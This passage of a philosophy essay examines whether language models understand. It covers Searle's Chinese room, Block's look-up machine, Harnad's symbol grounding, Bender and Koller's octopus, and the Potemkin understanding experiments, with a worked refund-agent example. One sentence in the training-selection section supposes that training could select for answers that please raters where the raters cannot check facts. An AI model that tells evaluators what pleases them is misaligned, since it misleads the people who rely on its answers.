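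The critics have a good answer to the memorised rulebook. A person's failure to understand something doesn't show that no process inside him understands it. In *The Mimicry Trap*, the neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro makes a similar point about brains, in which no single neuron understands anything. The stomach objection is weak, because nobody can discuss a story with a stomach. But these replies show only that Searle's conclusion doesn't follow. They give no reason to think that the second system understands Chinese, apart from its good answers, and Searle's point was that good answers are not enough.

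### How complicated is the rulebook?

Daniel Dennett thought the story misleads people by hiding the complexity of the program. He called it an "intuition pump", a story designed to produce a particular gut reaction. Readers picture a man looking up squiggles in a book. But Dennett argued in *Consciousness Explained* (1991) that a program that could keep up a real conversation would need many layers of processing and a vast knowledge of the world, including knowledge about its own replies. Someone who kept all that in mind might be less sure that nothing in the system understood.

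Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from 2024, has about 70 billion weights. To run it by hand, the man in the room would have to do roughly one multiplication per weight for every token. At one multiplication a second, a single token would take him about 2,200 years. It isn't clear that anyone's intuitions about such a process are reliable, including the intuition that it involves no understanding.

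Searle would reply that complexity adds only more syntax. He allowed his critics "any formal program you like" and insisted that the man would still understand nothing. This reply is consistent, but it depends on the third premise, which the room was meant to support. Dennett's objection therefore weakens the support for Searle's conclusion without showing that the conclusion is false.

### Simulated brains and other minds

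Suppose a computer simulated every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain as she understood a story and answered questions about it. According to the brain-simulator reply, anyone who denied that the computer understood the story would also have to deny that she did.

Searle replaced the computer with a set of water pipes in which each connection corresponds to a synapse. The man looks up which valves to turn, and the right Chinese answers come out. Searle said that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, and that the man could again carry out the whole procedure in his imagination. He argued that the simulation copies the formal pattern of neuron firings but leaves out the brain's causal properties, including its ability to produce understanding.

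Zenon Pylyshyn objected to this in a comment published with Searle's paper. He imagined surgeons replacing a speaker's neurons one by one with chips that have the same inputs and outputs. She would go on talking exactly as before, but on Searle's view she would at some point stop meaning anything by her words, and nobody would notice. Searle could accept this, or say that these chips might have the necessary causal powers, since he left open what materials could have them. Either way, we still wouldn't know how to find out whether they do. The brain-simulator reply bears on whether organisation or material matters for understanding, but it gives no direct support to the claim that language models understand, because they don't simulate brains neuron by neuron.

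According to the other-minds reply, we judge that other people understand Chinese only from their behaviour, so if a computer behaves as well as they do, we must judge it the same way to be consistent. Searle answered that he was asking what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. If the right computation and output can occur without understanding, then understanding must be something more than these.

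This answer separates two issues, but a tester still has to deal with the one Searle set aside. Elsewhere in the paper, he says we attribute minds to dogs and apes because we can't otherwise make sense of their behaviour and because they are made of similar stuff to us. He thinks we would do the same for a robot that behaved like a person, until we learned that a formal program explained its behaviour. But learning about the program should change that judgement only if we already accept that programs can't produce understanding.

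Gilestro suspects that knowing how a system was built often influences people's judgment of it too much. He imagines the same language model, with the same behaviour and internal workings, arriving in a probe from another civilisation, its origin unknown. He thinks many people would be more willing to call it intelligent. He accepts that a system's construction is real evidence about it, but asks how much weight that evidence should keep as other evidence accumulates.

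### Block's look-up machine

In 1981, Ned Block also used an example to argue that a system could give good answers without being intelligent, but he attributed the lack of intelligence to a particular kind of mechanism. He was challenging the idea behind the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In a refined version of this idea, a system is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to any series of remarks.

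In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block imagines a huge team of programmers who write down every conversation that someone could type in an hour and in which at least one party's contributions make sense. The machine then works as follows:

1. The judge types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random, and types its second sentence, B.
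3. The judge types C.
4. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one, and types its fourth sentence.

The programmers might choose all the replies to match the personality of Block's Aunt Bertha. The machine would respond sensibly to anything the judge typed, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". If it made a good pun, the programmer who thought of it would deserve the credit.

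He compares the machine to a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once, using each one's moves against the other. Jones's play looks brilliant until you learn how he does it.

Searle thinks it doesn't matter which program a system runs, so examining a model's computations could never show that it understands. Block thinks the kind of processing matters a great deal. He objects to extremely simple processing that relies on an enormous memory, but he says that some symbol-manipulating systems would be intelligent. He also warns against demanding that every intelligent being work the way people do. If Martians traded with us, wrote for our journals and made films we enjoyed, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent because their psychology worked differently.

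Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, rejects the lesson Block draws. He argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. If he is right, the example gives testers no reason to look inside a system. Block had considered some ways the machine might behave differently from a person. For instance, it can't discuss news from after the recording date, and it runs out of replies after an hour. Block answered that a castaway who has heard no news is still intelligent, and that people can't talk for ever either.

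### Why no language model is Block's machine

Suppose a language has 10,000 words and a conversation is 100 words long. There are 10,000 possibilities for each word, so the number of possible strings is:

10,000¹⁰⁰ = (10⁴)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰

Most of these strings are nonsense, but even if only one in 10¹⁰⁰ made sense, 10³⁰⁰ would remain. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Llama 3.1 70B takes up roughly 140 gigabytes, or about 10¹² bits. Even at one bit per string, storing all the sensible strings would take about 10²⁸⁸ models of that size.

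Block made a similar calculation. He assumed 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and an hour's conversation of 100 sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings. He replied that his argument needs only a logically possible machine, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. He also suggested ways to reduce the storage, such as using the 850 words of Basic English and storing a branching tree with one reply to each remark. These don't help enough, because if the judge supplies 50 words of a 100-word conversation, the tree still needs up to 850⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁴⁶, branches.

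Gilestro says that Block's objection "founders" on this practical impossibility. That holds against anyone who claims that actual language models are machines of Block's kind, but it doesn't answer Block's claim about the concept of intelligence, which doesn't depend on whether the machine could be built in practice.

The count also leaves much unsettled about actual models, because a narrow test needs only a small table. A table with 7,200 entries could hold the right decision for every combination of order age from 1 to 60 days, return limit from 1 to 60 days, and sealed or opened software. The 10⁴⁰⁰ figure applies to open conversation, where customers can raise any subject and word their requests in any way.

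A model can also memorise a lot, including particular test questions and rare facts, without memorising everything. Gilestro puts the training text of a model like Llama 3.1 70B at 4 to 15 terabytes, about 30 to 100 times the size of the model, so the model can't store it all word for word. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) measured the limit in very small models. With about 670,000 weights, the amount memorised roughly doubled whenever the sequences doubled in length, until it levelled off at around 2.4 million bits, or 3.5 bits per weight. If the same ratio held for 70 billion weights, the limit would be about 31 gigabytes, which is enough for some 30,000 novels and therefore for many refund policies.

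Interpolation between memorised examples is harder to rule out, because it doesn't require an entry for every string. Millière and Buckner report that language models produce text absent from their training data, which shows that they aren't literally Block's machine. But a simple template could also produce new text, such as a refusal letter with a new name and order number.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) takes the claim that models merely parrot their training data to mean that they are look-up tables produced by machine learning. Like the LOOK-UP program with its table of falling objects, such a model should fail on inputs unlike those it has seen. According to the paper, several recent tests strongly suggest that models do not always answer from such a table. This modest conclusion allows one model to compute some answers and look up others.

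### Does it matter that models learn their programs?

Programmers wrote the rules in Searle's room and the conversations in Block's machine. Training produced the weights that determine a language model's decisions about refunds. Its developers wrote the training procedure, but nobody wrote rules for those decisions.

This changes nothing for Searle, who said that his conclusion held however the system was programmed. The man in the room could follow a rulebook made up of trained weights and instructions for multiplying them. Unlike the rulebook Searle imagined, it would contain billions of numbers and few if any recognisable rules about Chinese words, but the man would still be carrying out formal operations without knowing what they were about.

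Learning matters more to Block's argument. He denied that a designed machine's intelligence always belongs to its designers. If engineers gave a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, he wrote, its intelligence would be its own, just as ours is our own even though our parents helped produce it. No developer thought of the sentence that a model writes to a particular customer, so we can't credit a developer with it as we can with the pun. The people who wrote the training text may still deserve some credit, especially if the model repeats a passage from memory.

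But a system doesn't become intelligent just because nobody wrote its answers. Block added that his machine would be equally unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it, because its processing would be just as simple. Training might also produce a look-up table. Learning does change how much the developers know. A programmer who writes a look-up table knows that it is one, while the developers of a language model have to find out by experiment whether training has produced one.

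### Does understanding require consciousness?

The Chinese room is persuasive largely because it is told from the man's point of view. He can compare what it is like to read the English stories with what it is like to shuffle the Chinese symbols. Searle's 1980 paper was mainly about intentionality, the way mental states are about things, but his later versions of the argument were also about consciousness. If understanding a sentence requires some conscious grasp of its meaning, then a test of correct use does not measure understanding, however hard the test is.

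Understanding something can't require being conscious of it at the time, since a Chinese speaker still understands Chinese while she is asleep. Searle later held that an unconscious state counts as mental only if it could in principle become conscious, which would cover the sleeper and exclude a system that is never conscious. People who hold an ability-based account can reply that the man's experience is irrelevant because understanding consists in what someone can do with the stories, not in a feeling. Gilestro avoids the issue by arguing only about intelligence and making no claims about consciousness.

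Searle argued that brains produce understanding through their causal powers, and that understanding is a biological phenomenon, like photosynthesis or the production of milk. He saw no reason to expect a computer simulation of understanding to understand anything, since a simulation of a rainstorm makes nobody wet. He thought it was an empirical question whether Martians made of different materials might have the necessary powers too.

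The comparison with rain works only if simulating understanding, like simulating rain, doesn't produce the real thing. But a simulated calculator gives real sums, and a program that simulates a clerk's refund decisions can send customers real money. The two sides disagree about whether understanding is more like the rain or the sums. Searle also never identified the powers in question, and until someone does, nobody can test a computer for them. He could reply that this is no reason to deny that they exist, since plants carried out photosynthesis long before anybody knew how.

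### Must "real understanding" make a difference?

Gilestro thinks that many sceptics about language models make an unjustified assumption. When they say that a system only mimics intelligence, they assume there is some further property, which the system lacks, that would make its performance genuine. He applies Ockham's razor, the principle that one should not assume more entities than necessary, and asks what this property explains.

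He puts the argument in terms of probability. Let I be the claim that a system is functionally intelligent, meaning roughly that it can achieve goals flexibly in many different environments. Let B be the evidence from its behaviour and M the evidence from its mechanism. Bayes' rule then gives:

P(I | B, M) ∝ P(B, M | I) × P(I)

The probability of I, given the evidence, depends on how well I predicts that evidence and on how probable I was beforehand. Now suppose that "real" intelligence requires a further essence, E, which makes no difference to behaviour or mechanism:

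P(B, M | I, E) = P(B, M | I, not E)

No observation of either kind can then raise or lower the probability of E, so people who already believed that the system lacked it will go on believing so whatever they find. Gilestro doesn't object to unobservable things that have observable effects, such as dark matter, which bends light. He wants sceptics to state in advance what evidence would change their minds, and to apply the same standard to people and animals.

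Gilestro directs the complaint at the philosopher Luciano Floridi, whose argument resembles Searle's. Floridi argues that language models lack intelligence because intelligence requires processing meanings and the models process only the form of texts. Gilestro objects that unless Floridi offers an independent test of whether a system processes meanings, nothing a model does could count against the claim that it processes only form.

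This is a fair challenge to someone who calls a model's performance mere imitation but can't say what would count as the real thing. It works less well against Searle, who introduced understanding to mark the difference between reading English and copying Chinese symbols, not to explain the room's output. He thought anyone could recognise that difference from their own case. The razor might still make us reluctant to say that a particular computer lacks what he had in mind, since we can't check, but by the same reasoning we couldn't say that the computer has it. And because Gilestro sets consciousness aside, his argument doesn't address the view that understanding requires it.

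Block's kind of scepticism easily passes Gilestro's test because it leads to predictions that could turn out to be wrong. Someone who suspects that a refund agent relies on remembered cases can predict that it will do worse with a 23-day limit than with a 30-day one, and that researchers who examine its workings will find little that tracks the number of days.

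## Does acting through tools connect a model's words to the world?

The man in the Chinese room only exchanges messages. Perhaps he would understand Chinese if something connected his symbols to the hamburgers and restaurants they stand for. Searle attributed this suggestion to researchers at Yale and called it the robot reply. In their example, a computer is placed inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, and its program makes the robot walk about, hammer nails, eat and drink. According to the reply, this robot would have genuine understanding.

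Searle answered by putting the man inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he returns drive the motors in the robot's limbs. He doesn't know this. He still matches shapes according to rules, and he understands no more Chinese than before. Searle added that anyone who makes the robot reply tacitly concedes his main point, that understanding takes more than symbol manipulation, because the reply adds causal relations with the outside world.

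A defender of tool-using agents can easily accept this concession. Strong AI held that the right program is enough by itself for understanding, but someone who thinks a shop's refund agent understands refunds can say that the program's connections to the world matter too. Searle's answer also infers that the robot doesn't understand from the fact that the man inside it doesn't, and supporters of the systems reply reject that inference. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) treats his argument as setting the task of explaining how a whole system can understand Chinese when the part that manipulates the symbols does not. Anyone who appeals to tools therefore has to explain what the tools contribute.

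### One refund, step by step

A refund agent has no limbs and often no camera, but its outputs do have effects. Suppose a customer wants to return a photo-editing program 17 days after delivery:

1. The model writes a command containing the order number. The surrounding software runs it, and the database returns a delivery date of 3 March and a price of £45.
2. The customer says that the seal is intact and agrees to the return. The model writes a refund command but gets the amount wrong, putting £54.
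3. The payment system rejects the command because the amount is higher than the price, and the software adds an error message to the context.
4. The model writes the command again with £45. The payment system sends the money, and the order's entry in the database changes from "delivered" to "refunded".
5. The new entry comes back as text, and the model tells the customer that the money is on its way.

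The words in step 4 both described a refund and caused it. In the other direction, the words "3 March" reached the model because a courier scanned a parcel that day. Chen and colleagues say that Toolformer and ReAct, two systems in which language models use external tools, have "direct contact with the world". The contact is less direct than this suggests, since a scanner and a database stand between the parcel and the model. But Searle's robot would also depend on a camera and a cable to detect the parcel, so the agent is much like the robot in this respect.

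Searle could also put his man inside the agent. The man would hand out the symbols for £54, receive the symbols for the error, look up what to do and hand out the symbols for £45, without knowing that he had paid anybody.

The correction in step 3 also depended on less contact with the world than it seems to. The payment system compared two numbers, and nobody looked at the program. If the customer had lied about the seal, all five steps would have gone the same way, and nobody would have noticed the mistake until someone in the warehouse opened the parcel.

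### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

The psychologist Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how a system's symbols could have a meaning of their own, instead of one that is "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He imagined trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more symbols, so the search never ends. Harnad thought this would be difficult for someone who already had a language, though cryptologists manage something like it because they know another language and know about the world. He thought it would be impossible for someone learning a first language, even with the whole of Chinese literature.

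Unlike Searle, Harnad thought the problem had a solution, which he sketched using the example of horses. Copies of what reaches the eye let a person tell two horses apart. Feature detectors, mostly learned, pick out the features that distinguish horses from donkeys and mules, and the word "horse" names whatever has those features. Once "horse" and "stripes" are grounded, "a horse with stripes" is enough to ground "zebra", and a person who has never seen a zebra could recognise one. Most words can therefore get their meaning from other words, as long as some are grounded in the senses.

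Harnad suggested that neural networks could learn the feature detectors from sensory images paired with feedback about their names. Mollo and Millière point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that he was criticising only symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols by explicit rules, while Searle's criticism also covers neural networks. But a language model trained only on text gets the names without the images. Millière and Buckner say it therefore faces a version of Harnad's problem, even though it is a neural network.

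Harnad thought that the ability to pick out the objects that symbols refer to has to shape the symbols from the start. Picking out those objects is most of the difficulty in grounding symbols, and he did not think that attaching a camera to a finished symbol system would solve it. By this standard, the payment tool does little to ground the agent's word "sealed". It would help more if the model had learned to tell photographs of sealed boxes from photographs of opened ones.

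He also limited what grounding was supposed to achieve. If a system could discriminate, identify and describe everything its symbols referred to, he counted its meanings as its own, but he allowed that it might still lack subjective meaning. He saw no reason to demand grounding from a machine that was only meant to do a job, though he suspected that ungrounded programs would make absurd mistakes. A program might answer questions about a scene very well, yet not "know" that a telephone still exists after somebody hangs up and leaves the room.

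### The octopus

The linguists Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied a similar worry to language models. They imagined two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and messaging each other through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it becomes very good at predicting what B will say to A. One day it cuts B off and answers in B's place. According to the essay *To Dissect an Octopus*, the test is whether the octopus can keep this up indefinitely without A becoming suspicious.

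The octopus handles small talk well. Then A builds a coconut catapult, sends instructions for it and asks what B thinks. Later an angry bear chases her, and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks. Bender and Koller expect the octopus to fail because it does not know what the words "coconut", "bear" and "stick" refer to.

A current chatbot would give A usable advice about the bear. This is weak evidence against Bender and Koller, because a model's training text contains plenty of advice about bears, while the octopus had only two people's messages to learn from. Keyon Vafa told the Harvard Gazette in 2025 that models also answer questions they have presumably never seen. His example was a question about the order in which to stack things to balance a marble on top of a beach ball on top of a stove pot on top of grass. But the question nearly states the order, so a correct answer does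 not show much about a model's grasp of physics. A better version of the octopus test would require the model to predict what would go wrong with an unfamiliar device from a description of it.

Even perfect advice would count only against the octopus example, not against Bender and Koller's argument. They argue that a system trained on form alone cannot learn meaning, because learning meaning requires a connection between language and the world that such training does not supply. They can reply that people who had encountered bears wrote the useful sentences, and that A supplies the meaning when she reads them. But the example was persuasive because the octopus was going to reveal its ignorance. If that never has to happen, their argument loses this support and becomes much more like Searle's.

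Its premises are also open to challenge. Developers no longer train most models on form alone. Post-training adds human rankings and checks on results, and some models also learn from pictures. Other critics think text alone contains more than Bender and Koller allow. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that embeddings, the lists of numbers that encode pieces of text in a model, capture relations between things richly enough to approximate sensory grounding. This would explain how an octopus that had read enough text could give good advice about bears. But it doesn't yet show that the embeddings are about bears, because the same pattern of relations can match many different things. Millière and Buckner note that such matches are easy to find, and that a match can determine what a system represents only if the system's success depends on that match.

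The answer also depends on how we define "meaning". *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) uses Gottlob Frege's distinction between a word's reference, the thing it stands for, and its sense, roughly the way it presents that thing. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but differ in sense. The octopus seems to lack meaning if meaning is reference alone, but if meaning includes sense, a model's internal representations might carry some of it.

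Millière and Buckner describe a 2022 argument by Piantadosi and Hill that a concept gets its meaning from its role among other concepts. Piantadosi and Hill point out that "perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although no such machine exists. Text provides a great deal of evidence about these roles. One objection is that Ned Block's version of the theory also required links to sensory inputs and behaviour. Tools could partly supply these links, since a model can receive a delivery record and issue a refund. But tools would not settle whether the statistical patterns a model learns amount to the inferences the theory requires.

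### Do models inherit reference from us?

The Harvard Gazette retells an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, in which an ant crawling through sand happens to trace a likeness of Winston Churchill. Most people deny that the ant has made a picture of Churchill, because it has no connection with him. But a language model that writes "Churchill" is connected to him through the people who wrote its training text.

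Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), whose argument Millière and Buckner set out, think this connection could be enough for the model's words to refer. They rely on Saul Kripke's theory of names, in which someone first names a person or thing, others pick up the name, and each later use refers to the same thing because a chain of uses leads back to it. Speakers don't need to know much about what they refer to. Someone who has heard only that Napoleon was a French general, or who believes false things about him, can still refer to him. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that models could refer too, provided they count as members of the linguistic community.

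Kripke also required speakers to intend a name to refer to the same thing it did for the person they learned it from, and it is unclear whether a model can intend anything. Koch (2025) replies that developers build models to continue the patterns in human text, which keeps later uses of a name consistent with earlier ones, as a speaker's intention would. Pepp (2025) thinks mechanical repetition can pass on reference without any intention.

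New names are harder to explain. Suppose a customer has two parcels and the agent calls them "parcel A" and "parcel B" to tell them apart. Nobody had used these names for these parcels before, so the model can't have inherited the reference from its training text. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), who raised this problem, propose crediting a model with the intentions needed to refer to things if doing so gives the most workable explanation of its behaviour.

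Inherited reference is limited evidence of understanding. If a person who knows almost nothing about Napoleon can refer to him, then a model could refer to refunds while knowing almost nothing about them. Emma Borg accepts that a model's sentences inherit meaning from the linguistic community but denies that this gives the model conscious understanding. The theory answers the objection that the agent's words are about nothing, but an agent whose word "refund" refers to refunds may still apply the policy wrongly in every case.

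### What training selected for

Mollo and Millière instead ask what a model's internal states are for, an approach Millière also describes in his survey with Buckner. Flies, for example, usually trigger a certain state in a frog's brain, but bees sometimes do too. If the state represents whatever triggers it, it represents "fly or bee", and the frog can never be wrong. Many philosophers avoid this result by appealing to history. They argue that evolution kept the state because it helped frogs catch flies, so it represents flies, and the frog has made a mistake when a bee triggers it.

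Training also selects among a model's internal states. Mollo and Millière argue that further training on human preferences keeps states that help the model produce factually accurate answers, and accuracy depends on the world. Next-token prediction alone seems to give states only the function of tracking words. Suppose training kept a state because it tracked the days since delivery and so led to correct decisions. If that state registers 40 days for an order that arrived 17 days ago, it misrepresents the order. On this view, a model doesn't need a body or a camera to represent the world, and having them would not be enough.

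A sceptic can object that raters reward answers that look accurate to them. Training might then select states because they produce answers that please raters, at least where the raters can't check the facts.

The theory also has an odd consequence for tools. A deployed agent's weights stay fixed, so a successful refund could select for the states that led to it only during training. But the shop in training may be a simulation with no parcels or customers. Chen and colleagues say that an agent in a virtual environment needs contact with the virtual things to understand them, as opposed to things in the external world. An agent trained only on simulated orders might therefore have states whose function is to track simulated orders, and the theory's defenders would have to explain how those states came to represent real orders.

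### Does thought need senses?

*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) repeats Harnad's demand in a strong form. It says that a system does not represent what its symbols mean if statistical associations connect its representations to each other but nothing connects them to physical things or experiences. A database query would hardly satisfy this demand, since it returns more text. Cheryl Chen requires a system to be embedded in the world in ways that go beyond the senses and include things like the frustration of having left an umbrella at home.

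In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023), David Chalmers argues that a being with no senses could in principle think, although with significant limits on what it could think about. He concludes that language models' lack of senses doesn't prove that they can't think, but he doesn't conclude that they do. The limits matter for a refund agent. Counting 17 days seems possible without senses, but it is less clear that a system without them could fully grasp what a broken seal is.

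### Contact, correction and a stake

Tools might give a model causal contact with things, feedback that corrects its errors, or a stake in what happens. The positions disagree about which of these matter:

| Position | Causal contact | Feedback | A stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searle | Not enough: it brings in more symbols | Not enough, for the same reason | Not enough if it is only part of a program |
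| Inherited reference | Essential, but the training text already supplies it | Not required | Not required |
| Selection by training | Required, but can come through text | Essential when it shapes the weights | Not required |
| Harnad | Must run through the senses | Needed for learning categories | Not part of the account |
| A life in the world | Required | Part of such a life | Plausibly required |
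| Chalmers | Not required through the senses for all thought | Not at issue | Not at issue |

Tools give a model more specific contact with the world. The training text links the model to parcels in general, while the database links it to the parcel that arrived on 3 March. For defenders of inherited reference, this gives the model more things to refer to but doesn't change how reference works.

Feedback can affect what a model does without changing its weights. The error message in step 3 changed the context, and the model's next command was right. On an ability-based account, correcting a mistake this way is part of understanding, even if the correction doesn't last. The selection theory is stricter, because its answer depends on how the model's states came to have their functions.

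A stake in the outcome is the hardest of these to find in a present-day agent. If the agent pays out £45 by mistake, the shop loses the money and the agent loses nothing. Patrick Butlin, whose work Millière and Buckner discuss, counts a system as an agent if it can learn to choose outputs that help it reach a goal over several steps. Many tool-using models arguably qualify. He requires more for desires, including a coherent set of learned goals, whereas most language-model agents get their goals from their designers. Penalising wrong refunds during training would be another kind of feedback. It would make the model less likely to repeat the mistake, but it wouldn't show that the mistake mattered to the model.

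## Can models use the ideas and facts they learned in training?

An agent with good tools still depends on what its model learned in training, such as what counts as software. Researchers have tested whether models can apply such knowledge. Some ask a model to define a concept and then test whether it can recognise or produce examples. Others train a model on facts about invented people and test what it can do with those facts besides repeat them.

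### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, ran the best-known experiment on whether models can use concepts they can explain. In their opening example, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. The researchers then gave it a four-line poem missing the last word of the third line, which had to rhyme with "out". GPT-4o chose "soft". When they asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it correctly said no.

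They call such a failure a potemkin, after the Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them. Their definition starts from the way exams work for people. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions will reveal the mistake. To make this precise, let X be the set of all texts relevant to a concept, including possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that assigns 1 to each text in X that it treats as valid and 0 to the rest. One interpretation, f*, is correct. A keystone is a minimal set S of texts such that, for any interpretation f that a person might have:

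if f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

A person who answers all the keystone questions correctly must therefore have understood the concept. This assumes that people misunderstand concepts in a small number of predictable ways, which is also why exams work. Kripke's puzzle about "quus" shows why the assumption is needed. If people could misunderstand addition in every conceivable way, no finite set of sums would be a keystone.

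Language models might misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't. A model has "potemkin understanding" of a concept if it misinterprets the concept but still correctly answers the keystone questions, which a person could all get right only by understanding it. Each example the model then gets wrong is called a potemkin. If models can misunderstand concepts in this way, a good score on an exam written for people doesn't show that a model understands the subject.

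### What the researchers measured

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2-VL 72B, DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. All of them came out in 2024 or early 2025. The 32 concepts comprised 12 literary techniques, such as the haiku, 9 ideas from game theory, such as Nash equilibrium, and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. Each model defined each concept, and the researchers judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. They used a correct definition as the keystone, and then gave the models three kinds of task:

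- **Classifying:** deciding whether a text is an example of the concept. For literature and game theory, each concept had five genuine examples and five false ones.
- **Generating:** producing an example that meets extra conditions.
- **Editing:** changing a text so that it becomes an example or stops being one, for instance by completing a haiku.

The potemkin rate is the share of these tasks that a model gets wrong when it has defined the concept correctly. For classifying, the researchers doubled the share so that guessing, which would be wrong half the time, would score 1. The published classification rate of 0.55 therefore means about 27% of the answers were wrong. (One version of the paper by Mancoridis and colleagues prints 0.44, but the seven models' rates in the same table average 0.55.) The researchers did not double the rates for generating and editing. The table below gives the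 seven models' average rates for each subject, with the classification rates halved.

| | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published potemkin rate | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Wrong answers overall | 27% | 40% | 40% |
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that the doubling inflates the rates. The doubling does make them harder to read, but the critique halves all three, which makes the models look better than they were. Gemini 2.0 had a rate of 1.00 for generating examples in game theory, with a standard error of zero, which is possible only if every answer was wrong.

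### What went wrong in the wrong answers?

The high rate for generating comes largely from game theory, where the extra conditions were hard to meet. A model might have to write a three-by-three table of payoffs in which every number is different and exactly four outcomes are Pareto optimal, meaning that no player could do better without another doing worse. A student could understand Pareto optimality and still need several attempts. In literature, a model might have to illustrate a technique in a passage that is about friendship, uses dialogue and includes the word "gravity". The researchers also checked these conditions, so a model could produce a good example of the technique and still fail.

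This explanation doesn't account for the answer "soft", or for the 21% of answers that were wrong when the model classified game theory examples and only had to recognise the concept. But sound is especially difficult for language models because they receive tokens rather than the sounds of words, so rhymes and syllables may be a poor guide to how well they apply concepts in general.

The pattern is reversed for psychological biases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes in generating or editing examples, but got about 31% of the classifications wrong. The labels may be part of the reason. Mancoridis and colleagues took 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists, recruited through the freelance site Upwork, judged whether each post showed a given bias, and the majority decided the label. In one post, a man worries because his girlfriend says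 little about herself and hides her phone from him. The psychologists had to say whether he shows naive cynicism, the tendency to assume that other people have selfish motives. Experts could reasonably disagree about this, and the researchers don't report how often the three psychologists agreed. Some of the models' errors may match the judgment of a psychologist who was outvoted.

### Does a model agree with itself?

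A model might answer wrongly because it has a mistaken but stable idea of the concept, or because it treats the concept differently from one question to the next. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models, including the reasoning models o1-mini and o3-mini, to write five true and five false examples of each concept. In separate queries, they showed each model its own examples and asked whether each was a true example of the concept.

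The models contradicted themselves in about 11% of cases (the published score of 0.22 is also doubled). GPT-4o did so in 32% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in about 30%, but o3-mini in under 2% and DeepSeek-R1 in 2%. The researchers conclude that models contain conflicting representations of the same idea. This conclusion fits GPT-4o better than some of the other models. Qwen2-VL had the highest potemkin rates for classifying and generating, yet contradicted itself in only 6 or 7% of cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted itself often but had the lowest potemkin rates for generating and editing. Incoherence therefore can't be the main explanation of potemkins in every model.

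Their second way of counting potemkins needs no human labels. It works as follows:

1. A model answers a question from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for language models.
2. If the answer is correct, the model writes five related questions and answers them.
3. It also writes a version of each answer with a subtle error.
4. In a new query, the same model grades the answers. Each grade that differs from the expected one counts as a potemkin.

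In one example, Claude wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers and correctly answered that they were third cousins, but then graded that answer as wrong. Across the nine models, 31% of the grades differed from what the researchers expected. They double this figure and report a rate of 0.62. They call it a lower bound because the procedure would miss any case where a model misunderstands a concept and approves its own wrong answer.

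The measured rate is a lower bound only if every disagreement shows a misunderstanding of the concept. A model asked to introduce an error may fail to do so and then correctly grade the answer as right. The instructions also told the grader to accept an answer only if its reasoning was completely correct, so a strict grader could reject a correct answer because of a clumsy explanation. The LessWrong critique notes that DeepSeek-R1 had a higher potemkin rate on this test than DeepSeek-V3 (25% against 19%, before doubling), even though it contradicted itself about its own examples less often.

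### Would people do better?

Mancoridis and colleagues did not give the tasks to people. They say that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes, and support this with selected striking failures. Those examples show that models make some errors very unlike human ones, but not how many of the errors were of that kind. The LessWrong critic, who also wants a human baseline, guesses that people would be wrong less than 20 to 30% of the time, but checking this would require testing people.

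The larger problem is the use of definitions as keystones. Ryle's chess pupil could recite every maxim and still played stupidly, and teachers often meet students who have memorised a definition they can't use. If people can give a definition without understanding the concept, then the definition isn't a keystone by the paper's own standard. This objection doesn't refute the general point about exams, but the number of potemkins depends on whether the chosen keystones are real ones.

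Mancoridis and colleagues considered a stricter keystone, which required a correct definition and up to four correct classifications. They then counted a concept as understood if the model answered ten further questions about it correctly. The score rose from 0.19 with the definition alone to 0.40 with four classifications added, a gain they call modest. The test is demanding, though, because a model that was right 85% of the time, with independent errors, would answer all ten correctly in only about 20% of attempts.

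As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a rerun of the study on later models, so it is unknown whether these rates have fallen. The models tested are several generations behind the current ones. The low self-contradiction of o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 is a reason to expect some improvement, but DeepSeek-R1 was no better than the others at generating and tied for worst at editing.

### A missing concept or unreliable use?

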